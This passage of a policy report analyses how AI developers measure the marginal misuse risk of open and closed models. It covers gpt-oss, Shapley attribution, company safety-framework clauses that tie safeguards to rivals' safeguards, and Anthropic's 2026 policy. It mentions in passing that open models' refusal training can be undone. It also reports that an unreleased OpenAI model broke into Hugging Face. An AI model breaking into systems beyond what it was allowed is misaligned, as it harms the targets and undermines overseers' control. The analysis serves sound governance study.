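1. Specify the threat.
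2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the existing defences.
4. Present evidence of the added risk.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models for misuse such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. OpenAI's study mostly addresses the fourth step.

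The US government soon took up the same approach. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, published a report calling for the government to monitor open models without mandating restrictions (NTIA, 2024). According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency acknowledged that quantifying marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even if one could perfectly predict a model's performance. The agency also recommended tracking how long open models take to match closed ones, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

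A policy brief that preceded the 2024 framework named closed models and existing technologies as two baselines for open models. An analyst assessing an early open model might have compared it with a search engine and textbooks, but by August 2025 existing technologies included DeepSeek R1-0528 and its rivals. A rule that compares new models with existing technologies therefore allows the gradual build-up of risk that Williams and colleagues describe. Some company policies and EU rules also compare a model with those already on the market, so they could allow the same build-up.

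### What the comparison left out

Test scores don't depend on how many people use a model. If gpt-oss and Qwen 3 Thinking were equally capable but far more people downloaded gpt-oss, more would-be attackers might come across it, and its release could add harm even though it scored no higher. This is plausible because OpenAI is a famous company.

Ease of use also matters, because a weak model that an attacker can run at home may add more harm than a stronger one that requires a rack of servers. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor and gpt-oss-20b on a machine with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. The worst-case tests covered only the larger model. Wallace and colleagues say they treated scores as the only factor in marginal risk, and that models might also differ in how easy they are to run or modify and in how often they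 make things up.

The comparison also did not cover later models built on gpt-oss. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the result. OpenAI placed such cases outside the scope of the review. Suppose gpt-oss enables 6 units of harm on its own and the retrained version enables 8, and that the start-up could not have built any model from scratch. The release-order rule assigns 6 to OpenAI and 2 to the start-up. The Shapley shares are 7 and 1, because the last 2 units require both companies' work and are split equally. A developer that assesses a model only on the day of release would not count OpenAI's extra unit.

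Open releases normally lead to retrained versions. OpenAI later retrained gpt-oss into gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for classifying content, and used the original models as the baseline for the safety tests in its technical report. This is a sensible way to check whether retraining made a model worse, but it means that any risk the original models already carried is not counted as added by the new ones.

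### Why nobody can withdraw an open model

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and, if necessary, shut the model down. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains why these options disappear after an open release. People can copy the weights, pass them on and run them on private machines that the developer cannot monitor. They can also often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

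The last-in contribution of a released open model therefore measures the effect of removing it, which nobody can do. It can inform the decision to release, but afterwards it shows only how the model's importance to attackers changes. Suppose an open model adds no risk today because attackers prefer a stronger closed one. If the closed model's developer tightens its safeguards next year, attackers may turn to the open model, raising its contribution above zero even though the model itself has not changed.

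The best argument for OpenAI's choice of baseline is probably that Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking are as permanent as gpt-oss. If gpt-oss adds little to them now, a later decision by a closed developer won't change that. A comparison with o3 is less durable because OpenAI can retire o3. Wallace and colleagues say they gave added harm more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because they would have no meaningful way to intervene after release.

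The same fact is also a reason to be stricter with open models. If OpenAI underestimated how much gpt-oss adds to misuse risk, it cannot correct the mistake by recalling the model. The developer of a closed model with the same uncertainty could release it, monitor its use and withdraw it if necessary. So there is a case for requiring a larger safety margin below the risk limit for open models than for closed ones, although the gpt-oss study doesn't propose a margin.

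### An open model as participant or as background

Suppose one open model has a stand-alone risk of 6 units a year, and two closed models, owned by different companies, have 10 each. Attackers use the strongest model available, so the total risk is 10 units a year.

If the open model is an ordinary participant, the slice method gives its Shapley share. Any of the three models could cause the first 6 units, so each is assigned 2. Only the closed models could cause the next 4, so each closed model is assigned 2 more. The open model's share is therefore 2, and each closed model's share is 4.

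An analyst could instead treat the open model as a fixed baseline. Its 6 units of harm will occur whatever the closed developers do, so the analyst assigns all 6 to it. The closed models together raise the harm from 6 to 10, and the analyst divides those 4 units equally among them.

| Treatment | Open model | Each closed model | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participant (Shapley share) | 2 | 4 | 10 |
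| Fixed background | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Last-in marginal contribution | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The background method amounts to averaging only over the orders in which the open model arrives first, which may not match the actual release order. If both closed models came out before the open one, the open model's release-order contribution is 0 when measured against all existing models, but 6 when measured only against existing open models, because there were none. OpenAI also left closed models out of the baseline when it asked whether gpt-oss advanced the open frontier.

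The background method has a clear advantage for future decisions because it assigns the two closed developers only the harm they could still prevent. If both withdrew, the harm would fall from 10 to 6, so the method assigns them 4 units together. Assigning 4 units to each would total 8, which is 4 more than they could prevent.

It is harder to say whether the open developer should be assigned 6. The argument in favour is that it created a permanent source of harm that others must now work around. The objections are that attackers are currently using the closed models, and that another company might have released an equally capable open model a month later. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during OpenAI's tests, which suggests that the second objection is often realistic.

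However, the risk from the open model has to be assigned to someone. Suppose one of the two companies with closed models also releases the open model, as OpenAI did. Before the release, each company bears 5 units of risk. If a regulator treats the open model as background and assigns that risk to nobody, each company bears only 2. The first company has then removed 3 units from its own share by releasing a model it can never withdraw. If the regulator assigns the background risk to the open model's developer, that company bears 8 units and its rival 2. If the regulator counts the open model as an ordinary participant and divides the risk by company, each still bears 5, so the release changes neither company's share.

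Now suppose a series of open releases raises the open model's level from 6 to 10, with each release advancing the open frontier by only 1 unit. The total stays at 10 because the closed models were already at that level. But together the releases remove society's ability to prevent 4 of those units by restricting the closed models. Wallace and colleagues recognise that small steps can add up, and say that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

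### How far open models now trail closed ones

That harm is preventable only until open models reach the level of closed ones. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The leading open model in its tests was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

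The two ends of the range come from different kinds of tests. On 70 short tasks, each requiring a specific hacking skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. One of these attacks had 32 steps, targeted a company network, and would take a human expert about 20 hours, AISI thinks. AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it used fewer of them, and says its method probably underestimates open models slightly. It also cautions that two closed models released in April 2026 were unusually large advances, which open models may or may not repeat.

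Price adds to the difference in ease of use between models. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable open model. An attacker who can afford many attempts may prefer the weaker model, contrary to the assumption that attackers always use the strongest.

For general capability, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index, similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had estimated a lag of about three months. For cybersecurity alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate of 6 to 7 months as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. The general and cybersecurity estimates come from different organisations that use different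 tests, so they don't show whether the gap is now narrowing or widening.

With a gap that short, a closed developer's safeguards mostly delay harm. If a new closed model raises the possible harm from 6 units to 10, strong safeguards might prevent the extra 4 for about half a year, until attackers can get the same help from an open model. AISI describes this period as a window in which defenders can prepare. The delay is worth having, particularly if defenders use it to repair the weaknesses that the new model can find, but an analyst who credits the closed developer with preventing 4 units every year after that overstates the benefit.

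A short gap also weakens any rule that compares an open release with all existing models. Open models usually arrive after closed ones of similar ability, so their release-order contribution on that baseline will usually be close to zero, however dangerous they are. For example, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open model at its release but was still well behind the strongest closed US models. If Z.ai had asked whether GLM-5.2 advanced the cyber frontier among open models, it could not have answered no as easily as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

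Tests by CAISI and AISI, which are government bodies, do not replace a developer's own assessment before release. AISI, for example, did not try to produce a worst-case version of the open models it tested. Its report mentions no such test by Z.ai or DeepSeek, though either company may have run one. There may be little outside pressure in the United States to run such tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber risk reviews of certain closed models but does not yet cover open ones.

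## Company rules that let safeguards follow a competitor's

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with rival models to decide whether to release it. Some companies' policies also let such comparisons affect how strong a model's safeguards have to be. If a competitor offers an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, the company may weaken its own or conclude that its model needs no special safeguards.

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which are policies that state which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does if it finds them. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. The six are from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

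### What the clauses allow

The most detailed clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It applies when another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. (Critical is the level above High.) If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on these conditions:

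- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The first condition is a last-in calculation applied to a safeguard instead of a model. OpenAI takes the rival's model as given and asks how much harm its own stricter safeguards still prevent. But it uses a different rule to decide whether a model needs those safeguards. The High threshold in biology works like a limit on stand-alone risk, because it compares a model with the tools available in 2021, regardless of what rivals have released since. In the 12-unit case, models A, B and C would all cross such a threshold. Each developer could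 then argue that its own safeguards prevent no harm while the other two models lack safeguards.

Under a less conspicuous passage, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that judges whether safeguards are sufficient, also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. This passage doesn't require an announcement or stronger protection than a rival's, so the committee could give some weight to a rival's weak safeguards without formally using the clause.

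Google DeepMind's clause concerns security, meaning the protection of a model's weights against theft. Under its September 2025 framework, the company may adjust its recommended security level if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. The previous version, quoted in the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), compared the model with widely available models that had not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks. That wording implied that a capability was tolerable if it had no record of serious harm. The later wording allows weaker security even for a very dangerous capability, on the grounds that thieves can get it elsewhere.

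The same update removed Google DeepMind's statement that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company still says its security recommendations will be of limited benefit to society unless the whole field applies them.

Meta builds the comparison with other models into its threshold. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta assesses whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and the model reaches the critical level only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If either of two models would be enough, neither is critical, so none of A, B and C would be. The test is much stricter when an attack needs several models together. In the hospital attack, both the flaw-finding model and the message-writing model would be critical.

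Read literally, Meta's test could also change a model's status after release. If A came out first, it would count as critical. Once B was available, A would no longer qualify if reassessed, even though it was as dangerous as before. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

Microsoft considers a model's uplift over currently available tools and information, including open-weight models, so its baseline rises with each open release. Amazon asks whether a model gives "material uplift" beyond public research or existing tools, such as internet search. If other companies' models count as existing tools, Amazon's baseline rises too. The table applies these rules, as worded in October 2025, to model A when models B and C are equally capable and have no safeguards.

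| Policy | Comparison | Closest rule | Result for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High threshold in biology | Tools of 2021 | Stand-alone risk | A crosses the threshold |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals | A rival with weaker safeguards | Last-in contribution | OpenAI could lower A's safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Public models with weaker security | Last-in contribution | Google DeepMind could lower A's security |
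| Meta | The same world without A | Last-in contribution | A is not critical |
| Microsoft | Current tools, including open models | Release-order contribution | A adds nothing if B or C is open |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools | Unclear | Depends on whether B and C count as tools |

### OpenAI's rewrite, and whether anyone has used a clause

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets Californian and European rules. The document keeps the 2021 baseline for biological and chemical threats but has no clause that lets safeguards follow a competitor's. OpenAI has not necessarily dropped the clause, since its announcement of the document said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

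OpenAI is revising its Preparedness Framework. In April 2025, it wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical capability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the rewrite had begun after a model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached Critical, and linked to the April 2025 framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to deployment. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by the end of that month, so the 2025 clause presumably still applies.

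Williams and colleagues describe no company invoking one of these clauses by October 2025. In 2026, OpenAI tightened its safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company expanded its monitoring and paused work on Astra until it could meet stricter security controls. The gpt-oss release involved a comparison with rivals, but OpenAI had judged the model below High, so it had no required safeguards to lower.

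OpenAI would have to announce that it was using its clause, but it would be hard to know if Meta, Microsoft or Amazon had relied on a comparison. They make their comparisons while deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a rival's model could affect any of their assessments without an announcement.

### Why a company might follow a rival down

Suppose attackers with help from an AI model would do 20 units of harm a year, and one company's model helps anyone who asks. If every attacker knows about that model and can use it, harm is 20 units whatever an equally capable rival does. Suppose also that the rival's strict safeguards deprive its legitimate users of 3 units of benefit a year, because the model refuses some vaccine researchers and slows down some security engineers. Keeping the safeguards then loses 3 units of benefit and prevents no harm. Williams and colleagues accept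 that this reasoning is intuitively appealing, but they criticise how companies might apply it.

The argument is especially strong for security against theft. A criminal has little reason to steal a model's weights when equally useful weights are free to download. A company that still spends heavily on guarding its weights might protect its own business without protecting anyone else.

Companies also worry about falling behind. Safeguards can be expensive. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in 2025 were the same six companies, says that a fixed standard could put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. It doubts that developers could sustain such a standard without industry-wide or international rules.

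OpenAI has since proposed a way to deal with the competitive problem without lowering safeguards. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a late 2026 blog post by OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calling for common capability thresholds. Every developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, so that those who put safety first would not lose out. This only works if rivals agree, and the clauses exist for cases in which they don't.

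The case for loosening is weaker if the rival has some protection. Suppose the rival's safeguards let through 50% of attackers and the company's own let through 10%, independently of each other. The chance that an attacker gets help from at least one model is 1 − (0.5 × 0.9), or 55%, so the harm is 11 units. If the company loosens its safeguards until they let through 40%, they are still more protective than the rival's, as OpenAI's clause requires. But the chance of getting help rises to 70% and the harm to 14 units, so staying stricter than a competitor doesn't guarantee that the overall risk stays the same. Loosening adds no harm only if everyone who gets past the company's new safeguards could already get past the rival's.

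Williams and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI's requirement to stay stricter than its competitor prevents one version of this. Two companies with that clause cannot keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to be more protective than the other. But a single developer without such a commitment could still lead several others to lower their safeguards to just above its own.

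### What a company would have to verify

Before loosening its safeguards, a company has to establish three facts, and Williams and colleagues find serious difficulties with each.

A company that wants to adjust its safeguards to follow a rival's must first show that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold. Companies find this hard even with their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model definitely needed them. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published test results that are incomplete, exaggerated or not comparable with its own.

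One company's caution can mislead another. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is a sensible way for a company to set its own safeguards, but a competitor might take the precaution as proof that OpenAI's model is dangerous and use it as a reason to loosen its safeguards.

Next, the company must show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Developers keep some safeguards secret for commercial or security reasons, and outsiders can't find them all by talking to the model. Two companies may also get equal protection from different safeguards. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards.

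Finally, the company must show that loosening its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. It has to decide how large an increase is meaningful and work out which safeguards it could relax, and by how much, without exceeding that amount. OpenAI's framework gives no figure for a meaningful increase, and its gpt-oss study gave none for a significant advance.

If a company had a hypothetical 80% chance of being right at each of the three steps, and the errors were independent, it would be right about all three only 51% of the time. Competition could push the real errors in one direction, because a company that wants to save money or release sooner has a reason to overrate its rival's capabilities and underrate its rival's safeguards.

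Open-weight rivals are a partial exception. A company can download an open model, train away its refusals and test its remaining capabilities without relying on the developer's account. The first two steps are therefore much more realistic when the rival's model is open than when it is closed.

### When loosening would leave misuse unchanged

Misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models. A small example shows how much harm can result when these conditions don't hold.

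Suppose ten attackers a year try a famous model, which refuses all of them. An equally capable but lesser-known rival helps anyone. Each attacker who gets help causes 1 unit of harm. Eight of the ten know about the rival, and six of those eight can use it, so harm is 6 units a year. If the famous model's developer removes its safeguards because the rival has none, all ten attackers get help and harm rises to 10 units a year.

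Suppose the two models have slightly different strengths, and the six attackers who can use both cause 1.5 units of harm each. Total harm then rises to 13 units, with 9 from those six and 4 from the others. A company that assumed perfect substitution would have predicted no increase, but the true increase is 7.

Williams and colleagues think attackers can probably switch models easily in most cases. It may be harder to move from a closed model, which someone else runs, to an open one that the attacker has to run. Attackers may also already be using the famous model. There may be no public information about what a rival's model can do, in which case some attackers will not know they have an alternative.

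OpenAI's requirement of a public announcement could make this last problem worse. The announcement is meant to hold the company to account, but attackers might learn from it that a competitor has a dangerous model with weak safeguards. In the example, the two attackers who had not heard of the rival could learn of it this way, and harm might rise before OpenAI had changed anything. The company could reduce this danger by not naming the rival, but outsiders would then find it harder to check the claim.

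### Two baselines and the drift between them

The clauses differ partly because they measure a new model's risk against different baselines. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reviewed developers' policies and found that they did not consistently specify whether they used a pre-AI baseline, such as 2023-level technology, or a post-AI baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models so far. A pre-AI baseline gives a new model's stand-alone risk, while a post-AI baseline gives its release-order contribution, which is the risk it adds to that of models already released.

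The baseline year matters a little because a 2023 baseline could include GPT-4, which came out that March. A model that matched GPT-4 would then seem to add nothing. OpenAI's choice of 2021 avoids this problem because it predates ChatGPT.

The gap between the two baselines grows with each improved model. Suppose five companies each release one model, and each model enables 2 units more harm than the last. Attackers use the strongest model available. Every company promises not to release a model that adds more than 3 units.

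| Release | Harm added over the previous model (post-AI) | Harm added over a world without AI (pre-AI) | Newest model's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 3.67 |
| Fourth | 2 | 8 | 4.17 |
| Fifth | 2 | 10 | 4.57 |

With a post-AI baseline, all five companies keep their promise and total harm reaches 10. With a pre-AI baseline, the second release would break the limit. A limit of 3 on the newest model's Shapley share would allow the second release and stop the third, but that limit protects less in a crowded market. If eight more companies first matched the second model, a new model with a stand-alone risk of 6 would have a share of only 2.38, so its developer could release it.

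The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose own members had written the clauses, warns of this gradual increase, which it calls "risk creep".

A limit on each release is also easy to avoid. A company whose next model would add 4 units can release an intermediate version first, so that each step adds 2. It may do this without intending to evade the rule, because companies often release small improvements anyway. The total also grows faster when there are more companies. If ten developers each add 1 unit a month, the total rises by 10 units a month, even though each can describe its own contribution as small. A limit on the total increase over a year would solve both problems, but the companies would have to share it.

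European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB. As Williams and colleagues explain, a new system must not be more dangerous than the state of the art. The principle is safer for trains than for AI models because a new train usually replaces an old one, so the total risk stays the same or falls. Older AI models usually remain available when a new one is released, and attackers can choose among them.

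A fixed pre-AI baseline prevents the drift, but once someone has broken the limit, it can block models that would add no further harm. Suppose the pre-AI limit is 3 units of harm, and a reckless company releases a model that enables 10. A second company has an equally capable model that would add nothing to that harm, but the limit still stops its release. The world loses the second model's benefits, and attackers continue to use the first. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed baseline ignores how real threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI.

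The Forum suggests that developers might commit to standards at least as strict as the industry's current ones, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. This would keep a company from falling below its competitors, but all of their standards could still decline together. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A company could follow all of this advice and still use a post-AI baseline for its own decisions, as long as someone also tracked the combined risk.

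### Is a competitor's recklessness an excuse?

Some critics reject marginal risk as a standard for dangerous work, however accurately a company measures it. They compare AI developers to a virus laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. They argue that the laboratory's conduct would be unacceptable even if another laboratory were equally careless.

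That judgement is surely right, but a correct marginal calculation also supports it. If the two laboratories' accidents are independent, the chance that at least one starts a pandemic in a given month is 1.99%. The second laboratory adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as the first. Williams and colleagues make a similar comparison with aviation, where a regulator would hardly let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. One airline's crashes don't prevent another's, so those harms add up too. The difficult cases are those where the second party adds little risk.

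Critics have also suggested that with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one should be roughly a third to a tenth of the total. On this view, counting only its marginal risk doesn't lower a company's figure enough to make an unacceptable risk acceptable. If the developers are identical, that fraction is each one's Shapley share, but a developer's last-in contribution, the risk it adds when all the others are already present, can be far smaller.

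A hypothetical case about loss of control, where the danger comes from the AI system itself and not an attacker, shows the difference. Suppose each developer has an independent 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such system determines the outcome, because a safe one would prevent dangerous ones from arising later. Each developer has a 10% chance of having made its system safe by the time it is built. The chance of catastrophe is therefore 90% of the chance that anyone builds such a system.

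| Developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance of catastrophe | Points added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 72% | 72 |
| Two | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 |
| Three | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 |

The third developer adds 2.88 percentage points, but its Shapley share is 29.76, more than ten times as much. The two figures are close only when the risks are small. If each developer had a 1% chance of success instead of 80%, the third would add 0.88 points and have a share of 0.89. Developers who use similar technology may also succeed or fail together, in which case the third would add even less.

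So the rough estimate is wrong for large risks, but the critics' conclusion mostly holds. A rule that let each developer add up to 3 percentage points of risk would allow the third to proceed when the chance of catastrophe was already 86.4%. Each of the three could also truthfully say that withdrawing alone would reduce the risk by only 2.88 points, even though an agreement by all three to withdraw would reduce it by 89.28 points.

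The last-in figure also assumes that the other developers would not react. If there were about a 31% chance that both of the others would follow when one developer stopped, stopping would reduce the risk by an average of 29.76 points, the same as the Shapley share. A company that expects to influence its rivals should consider that influence when deciding whether to stop, and also when deciding whether to loosen its safeguards. If loosening them leads others to do the same, the company causes more harm than the last-in figure.

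The same arithmetic works for misuse if attackers would do 90 units of harm when sure of getting help, and each model independently has an 80% chance of helping them. One model then enables 72 units of harm, two enable 86.4, and three enable 89.28, so the third again adds only 2.88. But the developers' incentives differ. Someone who believes their own project has a 72% chance of killing everyone, including them, has a strong selfish reason to stop, at least if others will too. The victims of misuse are mostly outsiders, so a developer may prefer to continue even if all its rivals would agree to stop.

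A careful newcomer can also do less about misuse than about loss of control. Some people at AI companies justify their work by saying that their involvement improves the odds of a good outcome, and for loss of control this could be true. If the third developer had a 50% chance of making its system safe instead of 10%, and each developer were equally likely to be first, its arrival would lower the chance of catastrophe from 86.4% to about 76%, because it would sometimes finish before a more reckless developer. Attackers, however, can choose among the models already available, so the careful company's model does not stop them from using a careless company's model. To reduce misuse, the careful company would have to do something else, such as helping defenders repair their software.

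## Anthropic's 2026 policy and the separate reporting of its own and the industry's risk

Anthropic used to have a rule that let its safeguards follow a competitor's. Under the policy it rewrote in February 2026, it promises to report how dangerous its own models are even when competitors' models are just as dangerous, but it no longer promises to keep that danger below a fixed level.

### The promise that Anthropic dropped

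The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, included an exception for extreme emergencies. Anthropic might substantially loosen its restrictions if, for example, a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

From October 2024 until the 2026 rewrite, a footnote in Anthropic's policy said the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones, because the risk Anthropic added would be "small". Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's clause uses the same last-in reasoning.

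Outside these exceptions, Anthropic committed in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". This is a limit on the stand-alone risk from its own models.

Version 3.0 dropped the general promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the earlier commitment as one that applied whether or not other developers did the same. This isn't quite right, since the footnote made it depend on them, but the promise still held unless Anthropic invoked the footnote.

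### What Anthropic still commits to

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to have still been the latest in mid-November, although UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was considering another update. The policy centres on four dangers: AI that helps people make known chemical or biological weapons, AI that helps them make new ones, AI systems that could sabotage important work, and AI that automates research. For each, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do regardless of its competitors, and what the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to alone.

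For known weapons, the two lists are similar. Anthropic will maintain or improve the safeguards it introduced in May 2025, and it expects this to meet the industry standard as well. The new policy is arguably firmer than the old one in this area, because it no longer includes a competitor's carelessness as a reason for Anthropic to lower those safeguards.

The lists differ more for new weapons. Under the industry standard, even well-funded and well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to reliably get past a model's safeguards or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute. Anthropic itself promises to cover more uses with protections at least as strong as its existing ones, and to identify the most worrying threats for policymakers. It doesn't say it expects to meet the industry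 standard here.

The threshold for new weapons uses a pre-AI baseline, such as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model reaches the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that, under that baseline, would require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists worldwide. If a competitor had already released a model that could replace these specialists, a new Claude model with the same ability would still cross the threshold. However, Anthropic commits only to its own list of measures when a model crosses the threshold, so a fixed baseline doesn't guarantee a fixed level of safety.

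Under the industry standards, developers should argue that attackers won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing their models. Anthropic doesn't give a baseline for this comparison. If the baseline were a world that already contained every other model, the developers of A, B and C could each meet the standard with no safeguards. Anthropic presumably means a world without such models, since it offers these standards as a way to keep risk low across the industry.

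### Promises that depend on competitors

In Appendix A of the policy, Anthropic makes further promises that depend on what its competitors do. Two of these promises could require it to delay a model. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

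Suppose a highly capable model without safeguards enables 12 units of harm a year, strong safeguards prevent all of it, and attackers can switch freely between models. The table shows when Anthropic would have to hold back a model without safeguards.

| Competitors' highly capable models | Last-in contribution of Anthropic's model | Duty to delay |
|---|---|---|
| None, and none coming soon | 12 | Yes, while Anthropic has a significant lead |
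| All have strong safeguards | 12 | Yes, until Anthropic matches them |
| At least one has no safeguards | 0 | No |

In these cases, Anthropic has to delay if its model would add 12 units, but not if it would add nothing. It has no duty to delay if even one competitor is careless, however careful the others are.

Anthropic's duty to delay doesn't always match the harm its release would add. If the only competitor's safeguards stopped half of all attackers, harm would be 6 units before Anthropic released its model and 12 afterwards. Anthropic would add 6 units but have no duty to delay, because the competitor couldn't argue convincingly that it had contained the risk.

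Anthropic's duty to delay when it has a lead can also end before the safety work is finished. If the lead is four months and the work will take six, Anthropic promises at most four months of delay. On a last-in calculation, this limit is correct if the competitor then releases an equally dangerous model without safeguards, because two more months of delay would prevent no harm, but it is wrong if the competitor would have waited too.

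Conditional promises are better at preserving good conduct than at starting it. If the developers of A, B and C each promised to match the other two once both were careful, the promises would stop any of them from relaxing if all three were already careful, but wouldn't require any of them to change if all three were careless. Anthropic does make one promise that a single competitor can trigger. If a competitor introduces a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

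For misuse, the larger gap is in the definition of a highly capable model. A model could be good enough at weapons design to cross the biological threshold but unable to automate AI research, and then neither promise to delay would apply.

It is also hard to tell whether Anthropic has a highly capable model. The company can meet the threshold with a model able to replace all its researchers, or by observing or expecting a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly because of automation. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. According to a document dated the day before, Anthropic did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But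 the promises to delay depend on Anthropic having, or being about to have, a particular kind of model, and the company did not say which future models it had in mind.

### Absolute and marginal risk in the Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, it must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It must then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It has also promised to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its marginal contribution to the industry's risk may be small. In the 12-unit case, the developer of A could not report a risk of 0 just because B and C existed.

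Anthropic uses *marginal risk analysis* to mean an argument that the risks from its systems are relatively lower in view of those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Such an argument takes other developers' models as given, as a last-in calculation does. It also compares Anthropic's systems as a group with everyone else's, so the company can't make one Claude model look harmless by pointing to another.

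Anthropic has to report on marginal risk in detail only when it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and when it is using marginal risk as part of its case for going ahead. It must then cover:

- how its current and future models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how the comparison affected its assessment;
- any benefits of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier;
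- what it has done to raise public awareness of the risks and encourage regulation.

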